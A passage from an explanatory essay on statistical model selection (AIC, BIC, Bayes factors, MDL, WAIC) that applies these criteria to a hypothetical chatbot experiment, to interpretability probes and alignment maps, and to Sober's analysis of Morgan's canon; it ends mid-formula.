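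For each parameter, AIC subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood and BIC subtracts half of ln n, where n is the number of observations. Because ln 8 is just above 2, Schwarz noted that his criterion favours hypotheses with fewer parameters more strongly than Akaike's once there are eight or more observations. With 300 replies, BIC subtracts 2.85 per parameter.

| BIC | k | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
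|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for everybody | 1 | 416.77 | 416.77 | 416.77 |
| User-knowledge | 2 | 301.13 | 301.13 | 301.13 |
| Cue-list | 6 | 321.05 | 312.92 | 288.19 |

The cue list has to gain 11.4 units to win on BIC and 4 to win on AIC. In outcome B it gains 5.51, so AIC favours the cue list, while BIC and the Bayes factor favour user-knowledge. In outcomes A and C, all three favour the same explanation.

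### What counts as an observation

They disagree on the margin. Half the difference between two BIC scores approximates the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so we can calculate an approximate Bayes factor for each outcome from the table above.

| Factor and hypothesis favoured | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by BIC | 21,000, user-knowledge | 360, user-knowledge | 640, cue list |
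| Exact, flat priors | 250, user-knowledge | 5, user-knowledge | 20,000, cue list |

BIC is too favourable to the user-knowledge hypothesis in every column, mostly because it uses n = 300 for every parameter, as if each had been estimated from all 300 replies. But each cue rate is estimated from only 50 replies, and each of the two user-knowledge rates from 150. If the experimenter uses ln 50 for the cue rates and ln 150 for the user-knowledge rates, the implied factor in outcome A falls from 21,000 to about 200, close to the exact figure.

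Kass and Raftery warn that n "needs to be figured carefully". They say it should match the rate at which the curvature of the log-likelihood grows, and for data like these they recommend the total number of trials, which is 300. Both 300 and 50 are mathematically valid, because they differ by a fixed multiple and BIC ignores constants. In the chatbot comparison, the ignored constants amount to a factor of about 108, and collecting more replies in the same proportions would not reduce it. Kass and Raftery note that, in general, BIC need not converge on the right Bayes factor even in very large samples. Its error does become small relative to the logarithm of the Bayes factor, so with enough data BIC should still favour the right hypothesis.

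BIC's penalty depends on the number of observations, n, which is harder to count when observations come in clusters. Kass and Raftery discuss an experiment on human memory in which 20 people each tackled 50 database queries. The first hypothesis was that people make mistakes when a query contains too many conditions, and the second was that they do so when its structure is too complex. The two models shared four parameters, and the second model had one more parameter than the first. BIC's penalty for that extra parameter is 3.45 units of log-likelihood if n is the 1,000 answers, but 1.5 if n is the 20 people. If the extra parameter improved the fit by 2 units, AIC would favour the second model in both cases, but BIC would favour it only if n were 20. According to Kass and Raftery, the right choice of n in such designs depends on which parameters are in dispute. The same choice arises when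 a researcher sends an AI system 50 variants of each of 20 prompts.

### Dependence on the prior

The exact Bayes factors depend on the flat priors. Suppose the experimenter had good reason beforehand to expect the chatbot to define the term for at least 80% of novices and at most 40% of experts under either hypothesis. She would then spread her prior evenly over novice rates from 0.8 to 1 and expert rates from 0 to 0.4. In outcome A, the Bayes factor for user-knowledge would drop from about 250 to about 4. In outcome B, it would change from about 5 to 1 for user-knowledge to about 6 to 1 for the cue list.

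The Occam factor explains the change. The prior for a novice rate is now one fifth as wide, so the data rule out less of it, and the penalty for that rate shrinks by a factor of up to five. The penalty for an expert rate shrinks by a factor of up to two and a half. The cue list has two more rates of each kind than its rival, so it could gain a factor of up to 156 relative to it. In outcome A it gains a factor of only about 70, because some plausible values lie outside the new limits. For example, the best rate for the misspelling cue is 0.82, and much of the posterior for that rate was below the new lower limit of 0.8.

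AIC and BIC would not change, since the best-fitting values and the parameter counts stay the same. MacKay accepts this dependence on the prior and treats hypotheses with the same parameters but different priors as different hypotheses, which the experimenter can compare using the data like any others. On this view, "each cue has its own rate, anywhere from 0 to 1" and "each cue has its own rate, in the range one would expect for that kind of user" are separate claims about the chatbot. The second is riskier because it makes counts far outside the expected range very improbable, whereas the first gives every count the same probability.

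A wide prior can decide the result of a Bayes factor. Kass and Raftery explain that an extremely spread-out prior on the parameter in dispute forces the Bayes factor to favour the hypothesis without that parameter, an effect sometimes called Bartlett's paradox. A rate has natural limits, but if the experimenter wanted to know how strongly message length affects the chatbot's tendency to define terms, the slope in her equation could take any value. Making an already wide prior on that slope ten times wider would cut the marginal likelihood by about a factor of ten without changing the fit. Kass and Raftery recommend recalculating the Bayes factor under a range of priors, for instance with the spread halved and doubled.

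BIC doesn't require the investigator to choose a prior, but it approximates the Bayes factor best under one particular prior. For nested hypotheses, and under some technical conditions, the approximation is close when the prior on the extra parameters carries as much information as a single observation. This weak prior suits an investigator with little idea of what to expect. One who knows more would get a different Bayes factor, often with a smaller penalty.

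Some Bayesians doubt that these methods should lead people to prefer small hypotheses. In *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), an exchange on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Gelman tells MacKay that he almost always wishes he were fitting a bigger model, and adds that bigger models need bigger prior distributions. For instance, a well-chosen prior for the cue list could make similar novice rates more probable without requiring them to be equal. The cue list would still have at least six parameters, but it would spread its probability over far fewer tables than it does with a flat prior.

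### Finding the true hypothesis and predicting well

AIC and BIC disagree in outcome B partly because they have different purposes. Schwarz assumed a fixed loss for choosing the wrong hypothesis, however close its predictions are to those of the right one, whereas Akaike was concerned only with how accurate the predictions are.

If user-knowledge is exactly true, the cue list's four unnecessary parameters still improve its fit by chance. In large samples, twice that improvement follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. It exceeds AIC's threshold of 8 about 9% of the time, and this probability does not fall as n grows, because neither the threshold nor the distribution changes. BIC's threshold is 4 ln n. With 300 replies, it is exceeded by chance about 0.01% of the time, and the probability falls towards zero as n increases. BIC, unlike AIC, is consistent, which means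 that when the true hypothesis is among the candidates, the probability of choosing it approaches one as n grows.

BIC's consistency comes with worse predictions when the differences between cues are real but moderate. Suppose the true rates are 0.80, 0.87 and 0.93 for the novice cues and 0.13, 0.26 and 0.39 for the expert cues. After 300 replies, the fitted cue list would predict the next 300 better than user-knowledge by roughly four units of log-likelihood on average. AIC would choose the cue list in most such experiments, whereas BIC would usually choose user-knowledge. With 3,000 replies BIC would almost always choose the cue list, but smaller differences would then be too slight to clear its penalty and still large enough to affect predictions. The worst predictive shortfall from using BIC grows with its penalty, from around 7 units of log-likelihood with 300 replies to around 26 with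 three million.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, examines this conflict in general. In regression problems, AIC is minimax-rate optimal, which means that its worst-case error shrinks as fast as any method's can. Yang proved that no consistent criterion can have this property. A consistent criterion must eventually stop adding unnecessary parameters, so the evidence required for each one has to increase with the sample size. At any sample size, the criterion therefore omits some real effect, and the resulting error grows relative to the best achievable worst-case error.

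Later criteria partly get around Yang's theorem by giving up the worst-case guarantee. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) uses the data to judge which situation applies, then applies AIC or BIC accordingly. In *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2018), Ding, Tarokh and Yang propose a criterion for time series. Like BIC, it is consistent when the true hypothesis has a finite number of terms, and it is meant to keep AIC's predictive efficiency otherwise. Both papers hold the truth fixed as the sample grows, whereas Yang's theorem concerns the worst truth at each sample size.

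Yang (2006) disputes the common summary that BIC is good when the truth has finitely many parameters and AIC when it has infinitely many. He bases this on a comparison of the methods on a straight-line regression whose slope may or may not be zero. He also found that the conventional 5% significance test performs poorly for estimation. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes pairs of regression hypotheses for which BIC is practically certain to choose the smaller one in large samples, although the larger one predicts new data better.

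As Kass and Raftery point out, the marginal likelihood equals the product of the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to each observation in turn, using only the earlier ones. For the three replies, the free-rate hypothesis gives the first definition a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, and the reply without a definition 1/4. The product is 1/12, the same as the average likelihood. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises a flexible hypothesis for its poor predictions at the start, before its parameters have been learned. In outcome B, the cue list has six rates to learn, and its marginal likelihood over the 300 replies is worse. This is compatible with AIC's estimate that the cue list will do better on the next 300 replies, because by then the rates have been learned.

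Neither AIC nor BIC corrects for the number of candidates considered. In *Model selection for stochastic dynamics*, Gerardos (2025) searches large libraries of possible terms for the equation behind a noisy time series. His criterion adds a penalty of ln(n₀/p) per parameter, where n₀ is the number of terms in the library and p is the risk the investigator will accept of including too many terms. If she drew her cues from a library of 100 and accepted a 5% risk, the penalty would be 7.6 units per cue. In his benchmarks, the criterion beat both AIC and BIC at identifying the exact equation and at predicting.

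### Bayesian replies to Forster and Sober

Bayesians can answer Forster and Sober's complaint about lines and parabolas by comparing families that do not overlap. The calculations above already do this, because a smooth prior over the six cue rates gives zero probability to the three novice rates being exactly equal. Schwarz's proof does the same by giving each smaller hypothesis its own share of prior probability. Forster and Sober regard this as changing the question, but the new question is a natural one for a chatbot, because the experimenter wants to know whether the surface cue makes a difference once the type of user is fixed.

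Dowe and colleagues object to Forster and Sober's goal of predictive accuracy. They think finding the most probable theory is at least as important, and they argue that the two aims can conflict. Their main example is the Neyman–Scott problem, in which every few observations bring a new unknown. If a laboratory weighs many objects twice each on the same scale to find out how much the scale's readings vary, each object adds an unknown weight, so the data per parameter never increase. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance approaches half the true value as the number of objects grows. Dowe and colleagues argue that pursuing predictive accuracy also leads to wrong estimates in such cases. The chatbot experiment avoids this problem because it has six fixed cues, but the problem would arise in a study that wrote a new prompt for every two replies and gave each prompt its own parameter.

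Forster had also complained that Bayesian estimates depend on the scale used for a parameter. The peak of the posterior for a rate need not correspond to the peak for its log-odds, though both scales describe the same possibilities. Dowe and colleagues answer that their own measure, the length of a message encoding both the theory and the data, does not depend on the scale. An extra parameter is worth including only if it shortens the rest of the message by more than its own length.

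MacKay notes that the marginal likelihood gives the length, in bits, of the ideal message for encoding the data under a hypothesis. Without any theory, 300 yes-or-no replies take 300 bits. In outcome A, the ideal message takes about 216 bits under user-knowledge and 224 under the cue list, and the eight-bit difference corresponds to the Bayes factor of 250. The one-rate hypothesis needs slightly more than 300 bits, so it does not compress the replies. A message that states parameter values explicitly is a little longer than the ideal. MacKay saw no advantage in the message-length approach and recommended approximating the marginal likelihood directly.

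Bayesians can also use prior probabilities to answer the subfamily problem. The hypothesis that copies the cue list's six best-fitting rates from outcome A has no parameters to average over, so its marginal likelihood is nearly 700 times that of user-knowledge. MacKay discusses an extreme version that he credits to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data would be exactly what they were. Its marginal likelihood is enormous, but there is an equally specific hypothesis for every data set that might have occurred, so each should get only a tiny share of the prior probability. The copied rates are one of about 170,000 distinguishable settings of the cue list. If they get one 170,000th of its prior probability, their advantage disappears, because multiplying their likelihood by that share gives the cue list's marginal likelihood again. This argument leads to the same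 conclusion as Fatollahi and Alishahi's demand for an independent motivation, and it also quantifies how much such a motivation should count.

The reply relies on a prior over whole hypotheses, but *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?* (2017) shows that some ways of choosing curves by their simplicity can't be reproduced by any orthodox Bayesian prior. This contradicts what Bayesians often assume, which is that a prior can be designed to favour any reasonable notion of simplicity.

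## When does a parameter count misjudge how flexible a hypothesis is?

The number of free parameters, k, is only a rough guide to a hypothesis's flexibility. AIC and BIC penalise every free parameter equally, but a single parameter can be enough to fit any data, and several can add almost nothing to what a hypothesis can fit.

### One parameter that can fit anything

Suppose an investigator gives each of her prompts a number x, and proposes that the AI system answers yes when sin(ωx) is positive and no when it is negative. The frequency ω is the only free parameter. If three prompts have the numbers 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, then ω = 101π gives yes, no, yes, because the sine is positive at 10.1π, negative at 1.01π and positive at 0.101π. Changing ω to 111π gives no, no, yes. Some frequency produces each of the eight patterns, and this holds for any number of prompts if each number is a tenth of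 the one before. It doesn't hold for every spacing. With prompts numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, no frequency gives yes, yes, no, yes.

Steven Piantadosi's *One parameter is always enough* (2018) extends the trick to points of any height. His curve is

y = sin²(2<sup>rx</sup> arcsin √θ)

where x = 0, 1, 2 and so on numbers the points, r is a fixed whole number that sets the precision, and θ is the free parameter. Doubling an angle shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and whole multiples of π make no difference to the squared sine. Each step in x therefore discards r digits of the angle and brings the next r to the front, so an investigator can store the height of every point in successive blocks of digits. Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) describes how Piantadosi fitted a scatterplot in the shape of an elephant this way, with a value of θ that he had to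 choose with extreme precision.

A program called *spfit*, based on a construction by Laurent Boué, fits a standard series of 468 monthly atmospheric carbon dioxide readings with a single parameter. That parameter has nearly 1,700 digits, or between three and four for each reading.

The chatbot experimenter could do the same by hand. She could propose that the system's behaviour depends on one number θ between 0 and 1, whose first two decimal digits give the rate for the first cue, the next two the rate for the second, and so on. In outcome A the best value is 0.888290243222, which encodes the cue list's six fitted rates exactly.

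| Outcome A | k | lnL | AIC | BIC | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-knowledge | 2 | −144.86 | 293.72 | 301.13 | −149.94 |
| Cue-list | 6 | −143.41 | 298.83 | 321.05 | −155.47 |
| Six rates in one number | 1 | −143.41 | 288.83 | 292.53 | −155.47 |

AIC and BIC rank the encoded version first and the fitted cue list last, although the two make identical predictions. Akaike's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires a likelihood with one smooth peak. Here a change in the third decimal place of θ moves the rate for the misspelling cue by ten percentage points, and the likelihood jumps up and down across the whole range. The marginal likelihood gives both versions the same score, because a flat prior on θ makes every pair of digits equally likely and independent of the others, which is the same as the cue list's flat prior rounded to two decimal places.

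### Counting the data a hypothesis could fit

Minimum description length (MDL), a relative of the message-length measure that Dowe and colleagues favour, also avoids the mistake. It measures flexibility by all the data that a hypothesis could have fitted. The investigator takes the highest probability that the hypothesis can give to each possible data set and adds these up. *The Stochastic Complexity of Spin Models* defines complexity as the logarithm of this total.

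For three replies, a hypothesis that fixes the rate of definitions at one half has nothing to adjust, so its total is 1 and its complexity is zero. If the rate is free, it can be fitted to each outcome. The best fit has a probability of 1 when none or all of the replies contain a definition, and 0.444 when one or two do. Adding these for all four possible counts gives a total of 2.89. If two replies contain a definition, the free-rate hypothesis scores 0.444 / 2.89 = 0.154, and the fixed-rate hypothesis scores higher, at 0.375.

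For large samples, Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, write the score as

MDL = −lnL + (k/2) ln(n/2π) + ln ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

The second term is close to half of BIC's penalty, because this score starts from −lnL and BIC starts from −2 lnL. In the third, I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the predictions change as the parameters change. The integral over the permitted range in effect counts how many distinguishable distributions the hypothesis contains. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000), in *Counting probability distributions*, describe complexity in terms of the geometry of the space of probability distributions. In that space, a one-parameter hypothesis is a curve, and Piantadosi's is an extremely long one that winds through most of it.

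For a single rate between 0 and 1, the integral is π. The total penalty is then 13.1 for the cue list and 5.5 for the user-knowledge hypothesis, so MDL favours the cue list only if it gains more than 7.6 units of log-likelihood. This threshold lies between AIC's 4 and BIC's 11.4. In outcome B the gain is 5.51, so MDL favours the user-knowledge hypothesis, as do BIC and the Bayes factor.

Myung and colleagues used two hypotheses from research on perception to test how much the third term matters. In these experiments, a person classifies a stimulus with two features, such as a sight and a sound, and each level of each feature has a parameter between 0 and 1. The linear hypothesis averages the stimulus's two parameter values, θ and λ. The fuzzy logical hypothesis combines them as θλ / [θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)], so two values of 0.9 give a probability of 0.99. Both hypotheses have the same k, but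 the fuzzy logical one contains about 6,248 times as many distinguishable distributions.

They then generated artificial data from each hypothesis. When the linear one was true, AIC and BIC chose the fuzzy logical one 51% of the time with a sample size of 20 and 17% of the time with 150. MDL never made this error, but it chose the linear hypothesis in 11% of the small samples that came from the fuzzy logical one. Two hypotheses about how people sort things into categories differed in flexibility by a factor of only 1.8, and for these the criteria performed much more alike. So k is an adequate measure of flexibility when the rivals use their parameters in similar ways, as the cue list and the user-knowledge hypothesis do.

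*Prior predictive entropy as a measure of model complexity* measures complexity by how spread out a hypothesis's predictions are before anyone sees the data. For the number of definitions in three replies, the entropy is 1.8 bits if the rate is fixed at one half and 2 bits if the rate is free and has a flat prior. The measure also captures the flexibility of Murray and Ghahramani's hypothesis that every division of the points is equally likely, which has no parameters but the highest possible entropy.

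### Parameters that do very little

Some parameters add less flexibility than k implies because their range is narrow. If the experimenter limits the rates to the ranges in her narrower prior (0.8 to 1 for novices and 0 to 0.4 for experts), the cue list needs to gain only about 3.5 units under MDL, instead of 7.6. It then wins in outcome B, as it did when the Bayes factor was computed with that prior.

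Limiting a parameter's range can also make it count as only a fraction of a parameter. The blog post *Half of a parameter* discusses criteria that replace k with an "effective" number of parameters. If a parameter's true value lies exactly on the edge of its permitted range, the estimate will end up at that edge in about half of all samples and can't fit the noise any further. The parameter then overfits half as much on average, so the correction for it is half a unit.

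Parameters also add less flexibility when they share information. The experimenter could suppose that the three novice rates scatter around a common average with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and do the same for the expert rates. Fifty replies determine a novice rate only to within about five points, so her estimate for each cue should give about 15% of the weight to that cue's own replies and the rest to its group's average. This hypothesis has six rates and two averages, but its effective number of parameters is about two and a half.

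Other parameters are idle because different settings give the same predictions. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) calls a hypothesis regular if each parameter setting gives a different distribution and the Fisher information matrix is always positive definite. The second condition roughly means that a small change to the parameters in any direction alters the predictions. The paper calls all other hypotheses singular.

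Suppose the chatbot misjudges its user with probability m, and gives definitions at rate a to users it takes for novices and at rate b to the rest. These three parameters produce only two observable rates. Setting m to 0, a to 0.867 and b to 0.26 gives the same predictions as setting them to 0.1, 0.943 and 0.184. This version fits no better than the original user-knowledge hypothesis, but its AIC is 2 points worse and its BIC 5.7 points worse because both criteria penalise the third parameter.

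If the system in fact treats novices and experts alike, two sets of parameter values fit. Either a equals b and m can be anything, or the system guesses at random (m = ½) and a and b can differ as long as their average is right. The likelihood then has two crossing ridges, whereas BIC assumes a single peak. Watanabe's theory replaces k/2 in the penalty with the real log canonical threshold, a number that depends on the shape of the ridges. Here it is 1 instead of 1.5, and subtracting a further term, ln ln n, makes the penalty smaller still. With 300 replies the penalty is about 4.0 units of log-likelihood, leaving aside terms that stay bounded as n grows, compared with 8.6 under BIC.

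The threshold depends on the truth, which the experimenter doesn't know. Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, lets her estimate the log marginal likelihood without knowing it. She raises the likelihood to the power 1/ln n (0.175 for 300 replies), multiplies by the prior, and averages the log-likelihood over the resulting distribution. In a regular hypothesis, this average is lower than the maximum log-likelihood by ½ ln n per parameter, which matches BIC's penalty. Idle directions lower it less. Watanabe proved that WBIC has the same large-sample expansion as the log marginal likelihood (apart from the sign), even for singular hypotheses.

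WAIC is the corresponding criterion for prediction. It scores each reply by its average probability over the posterior, then subtracts a penalty for how much the reply's log probability varies across the posterior. An idle parameter doesn't add to this variation, so it adds no penalty. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) reports that WAIC is equivalent in large samples to Bayes cross-validation, which predicts each observation from all the others.

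Singular hypotheses are common. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) counts any hypothesis with layers, hidden variables or grammatical rules as singular. The hypothesis that an AI system keeps a fallible estimate of its user includes a hidden variable, so BIC will often penalise it too heavily.

### When the marginal likelihood misleads

The marginal likelihood is a better measure of flexibility than k, but it can still be a poor guide to prediction. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Lotfi and colleagues argued that the marginal likelihood measures how likely a hypothesis was to generate the data from its prior, which is only loosely related to how well the hypothesis will predict after training. Among neural network architectures, they found that a higher marginal likelihood could go with worse predictions on new data. Their alternative, the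 conditional marginal likelihood, leaves out the predictions for an initial part of the data, and it tracked performance on new data across a range of sample sizes.

Outcome B shows the difference. Suppose the first 25 replies to each of the six cues contained 24, 19, 22, 4, 9 and 6 definitions, about half of each final count. Over those 150 replies, the cue list's six rates still have to be estimated, and the Bayes factor is about 10 to 1 for the user-knowledge hypothesis. Over the remaining 150, it is about 2 to 1 for the cue list. Together, these give the full Bayes factor of 5 for user-knowledge. An experimenter predicting the chatbot's next replies should give more weight to the second figure, which favours the cue list, as AIC does.

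### Sentences without a parameter count

People often explain AI behaviour by saying "it is matching patterns" or "it wants to please". Neither explanation has a defined number of parameters, k, until somebody writes down what behaviour it allows. If people can add a new pattern to the first explanation whenever a result is surprising, it fits every possible table of counts.

We can state "it wants to please" in three ways, assuming that novices like definitions and experts find them annoying. In the first, the system always tries to please and slips up at the same rate for every user. It slips up in 59 of the 300 replies. The second version has one rate for novices and another for experts, and the third lets the system's eagerness to please differ for each of the six kinds of message.

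| Version of "it wants to please" | k | AIC penalty | BIC penalty | AIC, outcome A | AIC, outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate of slips | 1 | 2 | 5.7 | 299.45 | 299.45 |
| One rate per group | 2 | 4 | 11.4 | 293.72 | 293.72 |
| One rate per kind of message | 6 | 12 | 34.2 | 298.83 | 265.97 |

Of the three versions, the second does best in outcome A and the third does best in outcome C. The third has the same formula as the cue list, so anyone who reports that "it wants to please" beat or lost to a rival has to say which version they scored.

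Psychologists have more practice at this translation. *The impact of subjective recognition experiences on recognition heuristic use* takes three verbal accounts of when people rely on recognising something and writes them as restrictions on the same parameters. On one account two probabilities are equal, on another the first is lower, and on the third it is higher. Equality removes a parameter, but an inequality leaves k unchanged while ruling out half of the possible pairs of values. AIC and BIC don't reflect that narrower range. If the chatbot experimenter refined the user-knowledge hypothesis to say that novices get definitions more often than experts, its marginal likelihood would almost double, but its AIC and BIC would stay the same.

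### Hidden parameters in claims about internals

The user-knowledge hypothesis has two parameters as a claim about behaviour. If the experimenter also claims to have found where the system represents the user's knowledge, she needs a map from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) to the variable "the user knows the term". She usually fits this map to data, so its adjustable numbers are parameters too.

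The simplest such map is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. A linear probe on 768 activations, the number in the standard version of the language model BERT, has 769 parameters. It could almost certainly sort 300 differently worded messages perfectly into any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss.

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wrote *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) in response to a series of odd results, including studies in which probes did as well on random vectors as on a trained network's activations. They treated each combination of a representation and a type of probe as one hypothesis and scored it by its marginal likelihood. For each representation, they kept the best-scoring probe from a set of linear probes and small neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

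They applied this to 28 tasks, such as predicting a word's tense in several languages or whether one English sentence follows from another. Random vectors never scored better than trained representations. The best probe for random vectors was a linear one that always guessed the most common answer. For trained representations of single words, the best probe was usually non-linear, so a linear probe isn't automatically the fairest choice. Linear probes could also overfit. When Immer and colleagues let the method restrict each weight separately, it pushed many weights to nearly zero, so even a linear probe's parameter count overstated its flexibility. The older fastText, which builds a word's vector from fragments of its spelling, scored better than BERT for tense.

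This approach is limited because it summarises everything in one number. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that such a score measures how much a representation helps with a task but can't be used to test rival accounts of why it helps.

Researchers also make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test this, a researcher converts the network's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function, called the alignment map, and assigns some of these coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. She replaces their values with those from a different input, converts the coordinates back into activations, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

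Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to any output. The map supplies the flexibility here, as θ does in Piantadosi's curve.

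In their experiments, they went further than the theorem and also found such matches in networks that could not do the task. In one task, a small network was given two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A flexible non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. In another task, Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a non-linear map, the proposed algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised networks of every size. The largest network began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the network had finished training.

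Sutter and colleagues exposed some of this overfitting when they tested the map on sentences with names absent from its training data, and accuracy was low. A researcher can therefore use the same remedy as the chatbot experimenter and score a fitted map on fresh cases, as long as they differ enough from the training cases. The test sentences in the main experiments were also new, but the map still succeeded on networks that had learned nothing.

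Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the trivial matches, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information is stored in other ways. They see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. A researcher could score maps by marginal likelihood, as Immer and colleagues do for probes, but she would first have to choose a prior over maps, which would contain her assumptions about how networks store information.

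## Does any of these criteria favour a lower-level mechanism as such?

None of these criteria favours a lower-level mechanism as such. AIC and BIC depend only on lnL, k and n, and the marginal likelihood depends only on the likelihood and the prior over parameters, so the kind of process a hypothesis describes does not itself affect the score. If two hypotheses allow the same probability distributions, with the same prior over them, they get the same score, even if one explains the behaviour by the AI system's estimate of its user and the other by a reflex.

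### A cue that sorts the messages the same way

In outcome A, the cue list scored worse than user-knowledge because it had six rates, but a lower-level hypothesis need not have so many. Suppose all three expert messages contain technical vocabulary besides the term itself, as the title of a research paper usually does, and none of the novice messages contains any. Somebody could then propose that the system simply reacts to jargon, with one rate of definitions for messages that contain it and another for messages that don't, and forms no estimate of the user.

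| Outcome A | Level | k | lnL | AIC | BIC | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-knowledge | higher | 2 | −144.86 | 293.72 | 301.13 | −149.94 |
| Reacts to jargon | lower | 2 | −144.86 | 293.72 | 301.13 | −149.94 |
| Cue-list | lower | 6 | −143.41 | 298.83 | 321.05 | −155.47 |

The jargon and user-knowledge hypotheses divide the six messages in the same way, so they also tie in outcomes B and C. MDL, WAIC and WBIC can't separate them either, because those criteria also work from the probabilities that a hypothesis gives to data.

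A Bayesian could break the tie by giving the two hypotheses different priors over the rates. If only the jargon hypothesis had the narrower prior (0.8 to 1 without jargon and 0 to 0.4 with it), its marginal likelihood would be about 12 times higher. But the user-knowledge hypothesis would gain the same factor with the same prior.

New data could also break the tie. The experimenter might add a seventh message, in which a user who claims to be new to the field pastes in a sentence full of jargon and asks about one term. If the system defines the term in 42 of 50 replies, the user-knowledge hypothesis fits all seven messages better by 27 units of log-likelihood. If it defines the term in 13, the jargon hypothesis fits better by 32 units. Both hypotheses still have two parameters, so every criterion favours the one that fits better.

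### Kinds of parameters and numbers of parameters

*Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* asks whether model selection can justify Morgan's canon. Sober points out that the canon expresses "a preference concerning kinds of parameters, not numbers of parameters". If two hypotheses fit equally well, the canon favours the lower-level one even if it has many adjustable parameters and its rival has only a few. Sober finds it hard to see how this preference could make sense in terms of AIC.

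Sober compares it with an invented study of lung cancer in four groups of 1,000 people, divided by whether they smoke and whether they have been exposed to asbestos. The hypotheses that only smoking matters and that only asbestos matters have two parameters each, so they carry the same penalty. The smoking hypothesis fits about ten units better on his figures, so it would win on fit alone. The number of causes doesn't matter in itself either. In another of his examples, many genes affect an organism's chance of survival, and each favourable copy raises that chance by the same amount. This hypothesis has two parameters, the baseline and the increment, whether there are three genes or three hundred.

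Probability theory might seem to offer another defence of the canon. Researchers on animal minds often use Daniel Dennett's ranking of mental states by order. A dog's belief that there is a bone in the garden is first-order because it isn't about anybody's mind. Its belief that its owner sees it digging is second-order. Sober makes the usual assumption that anything with second-order states also has first-order ones. On that assumption, an animal can never be more likely to have second-order states than first-order ones, whatever the evidence, just as a basket can't be more likely to hold at least two apples than at least one.

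The canon concerns a different comparison, between an animal with only first-order states and one that also has second-order states. These hypotheses exclude each other, like "the basket holds exactly one apple" and "the basket holds exactly two apples", and the axioms of probability don't make either more probable. A Bayesian who follows the canon therefore has to give the second-order hypothesis a lower prior probability, and Sober asks what could justify this. For apples, we would want data about baskets or a well-confirmed theory of how people fill them. Researchers have no comparable data on how common second-order states are among animals, and they are supposed to apply the canon before they have any.

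One could postulate the prior, but Sober replies with Bertrand Russell's remark that postulation has all the advantages of theft over honest toil. In his chapter, Sober also rejects Morgan's own evolutionary argument, although he and Clatterbuck call it a good argument in the title of their 2025 article.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

Sober's main case comes from experiments by Brian Hare and colleagues, in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. When an opaque barrier hid one piece from the dominant and another lay in the open, the subordinate tended to go for the hidden piece. It showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. In later experiments, subordinates went for hidden food more often if the dominant had not watched the experimenters put it there.

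The second-order hypothesis Sober considers has two parameters, the chance that the subordinate takes food it believes the dominant has seen and the chance that it takes food it believes the dominant has not seen. The first-order hypothesis mentions only beliefs about the physical situation. It has six parameters, with a pair of rates for whether there is an opaque barrier, a pair for whether there is a transparent one, and a pair for whether the dominant was present when the food was hidden.

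These are the same numbers as in the chatbot example, and the hypotheses are nested in the same way, because setting the six rates equal wherever the dominant's view of the food is the same leaves only two distinct rates. The first-order hypothesis therefore gets the better AIC score only if its log-likelihood is higher by more than 4. Sober doesn't calculate the scores, and claims only that the second-order hypothesis may have the better one. He adds that its advantage in parameter count could grow with further kinds of experiment, because a first-order hypothesis might need new rates for each.

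From this he derives a refined version of the canon, which researchers on animal behaviour also call the principle of conservatism. Suppose one hypothesis posits only lower-order states, with n parameters, and another adds higher-order states, with m additional parameters. If they fit equally well, the first is better. But if positing higher-order states reduces the total number of parameters without worsening the fit, parsimony favours positing them.

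Sceptics reply that an animal can't read minds without reading behaviour first. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued in *Chimpanzee minds* (2003) that crediting chimpanzees with concepts of mental states adds no explanatory power or economy. Povinelli has since called this the Asymmetric Dependency Problem. Higher-order states depend on first-order representations, and he holds that those representations are enough to explain the results. On this view, Sober should compare the first-order hypothesis with one that includes states of both orders.

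Sober accepts that second-order beliefs depend on first-order ones but denies that this has to add parameters. On the combined hypothesis, the physical situation causes various first-order beliefs, these cause one second-order belief, and that belief affects what the animal does. If every step before the action follows with certainty, only the two rates at the last step need to be estimated. Similarly, a chatbot that estimates what its user knows must first register the wording of the message. This extra stage adds no parameters unless the registering can fail at an unknown rate.

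### When the system can misjudge its user

So the small parameter count depends on an assumption, which Sober states openly. Let P be the physical situation, B the belief and A the action. If the situation affects the action only through the belief, then

Pr(A | P) = Pr(A | B) Pr(B | P) + Pr(A | not B) Pr(not B | P)

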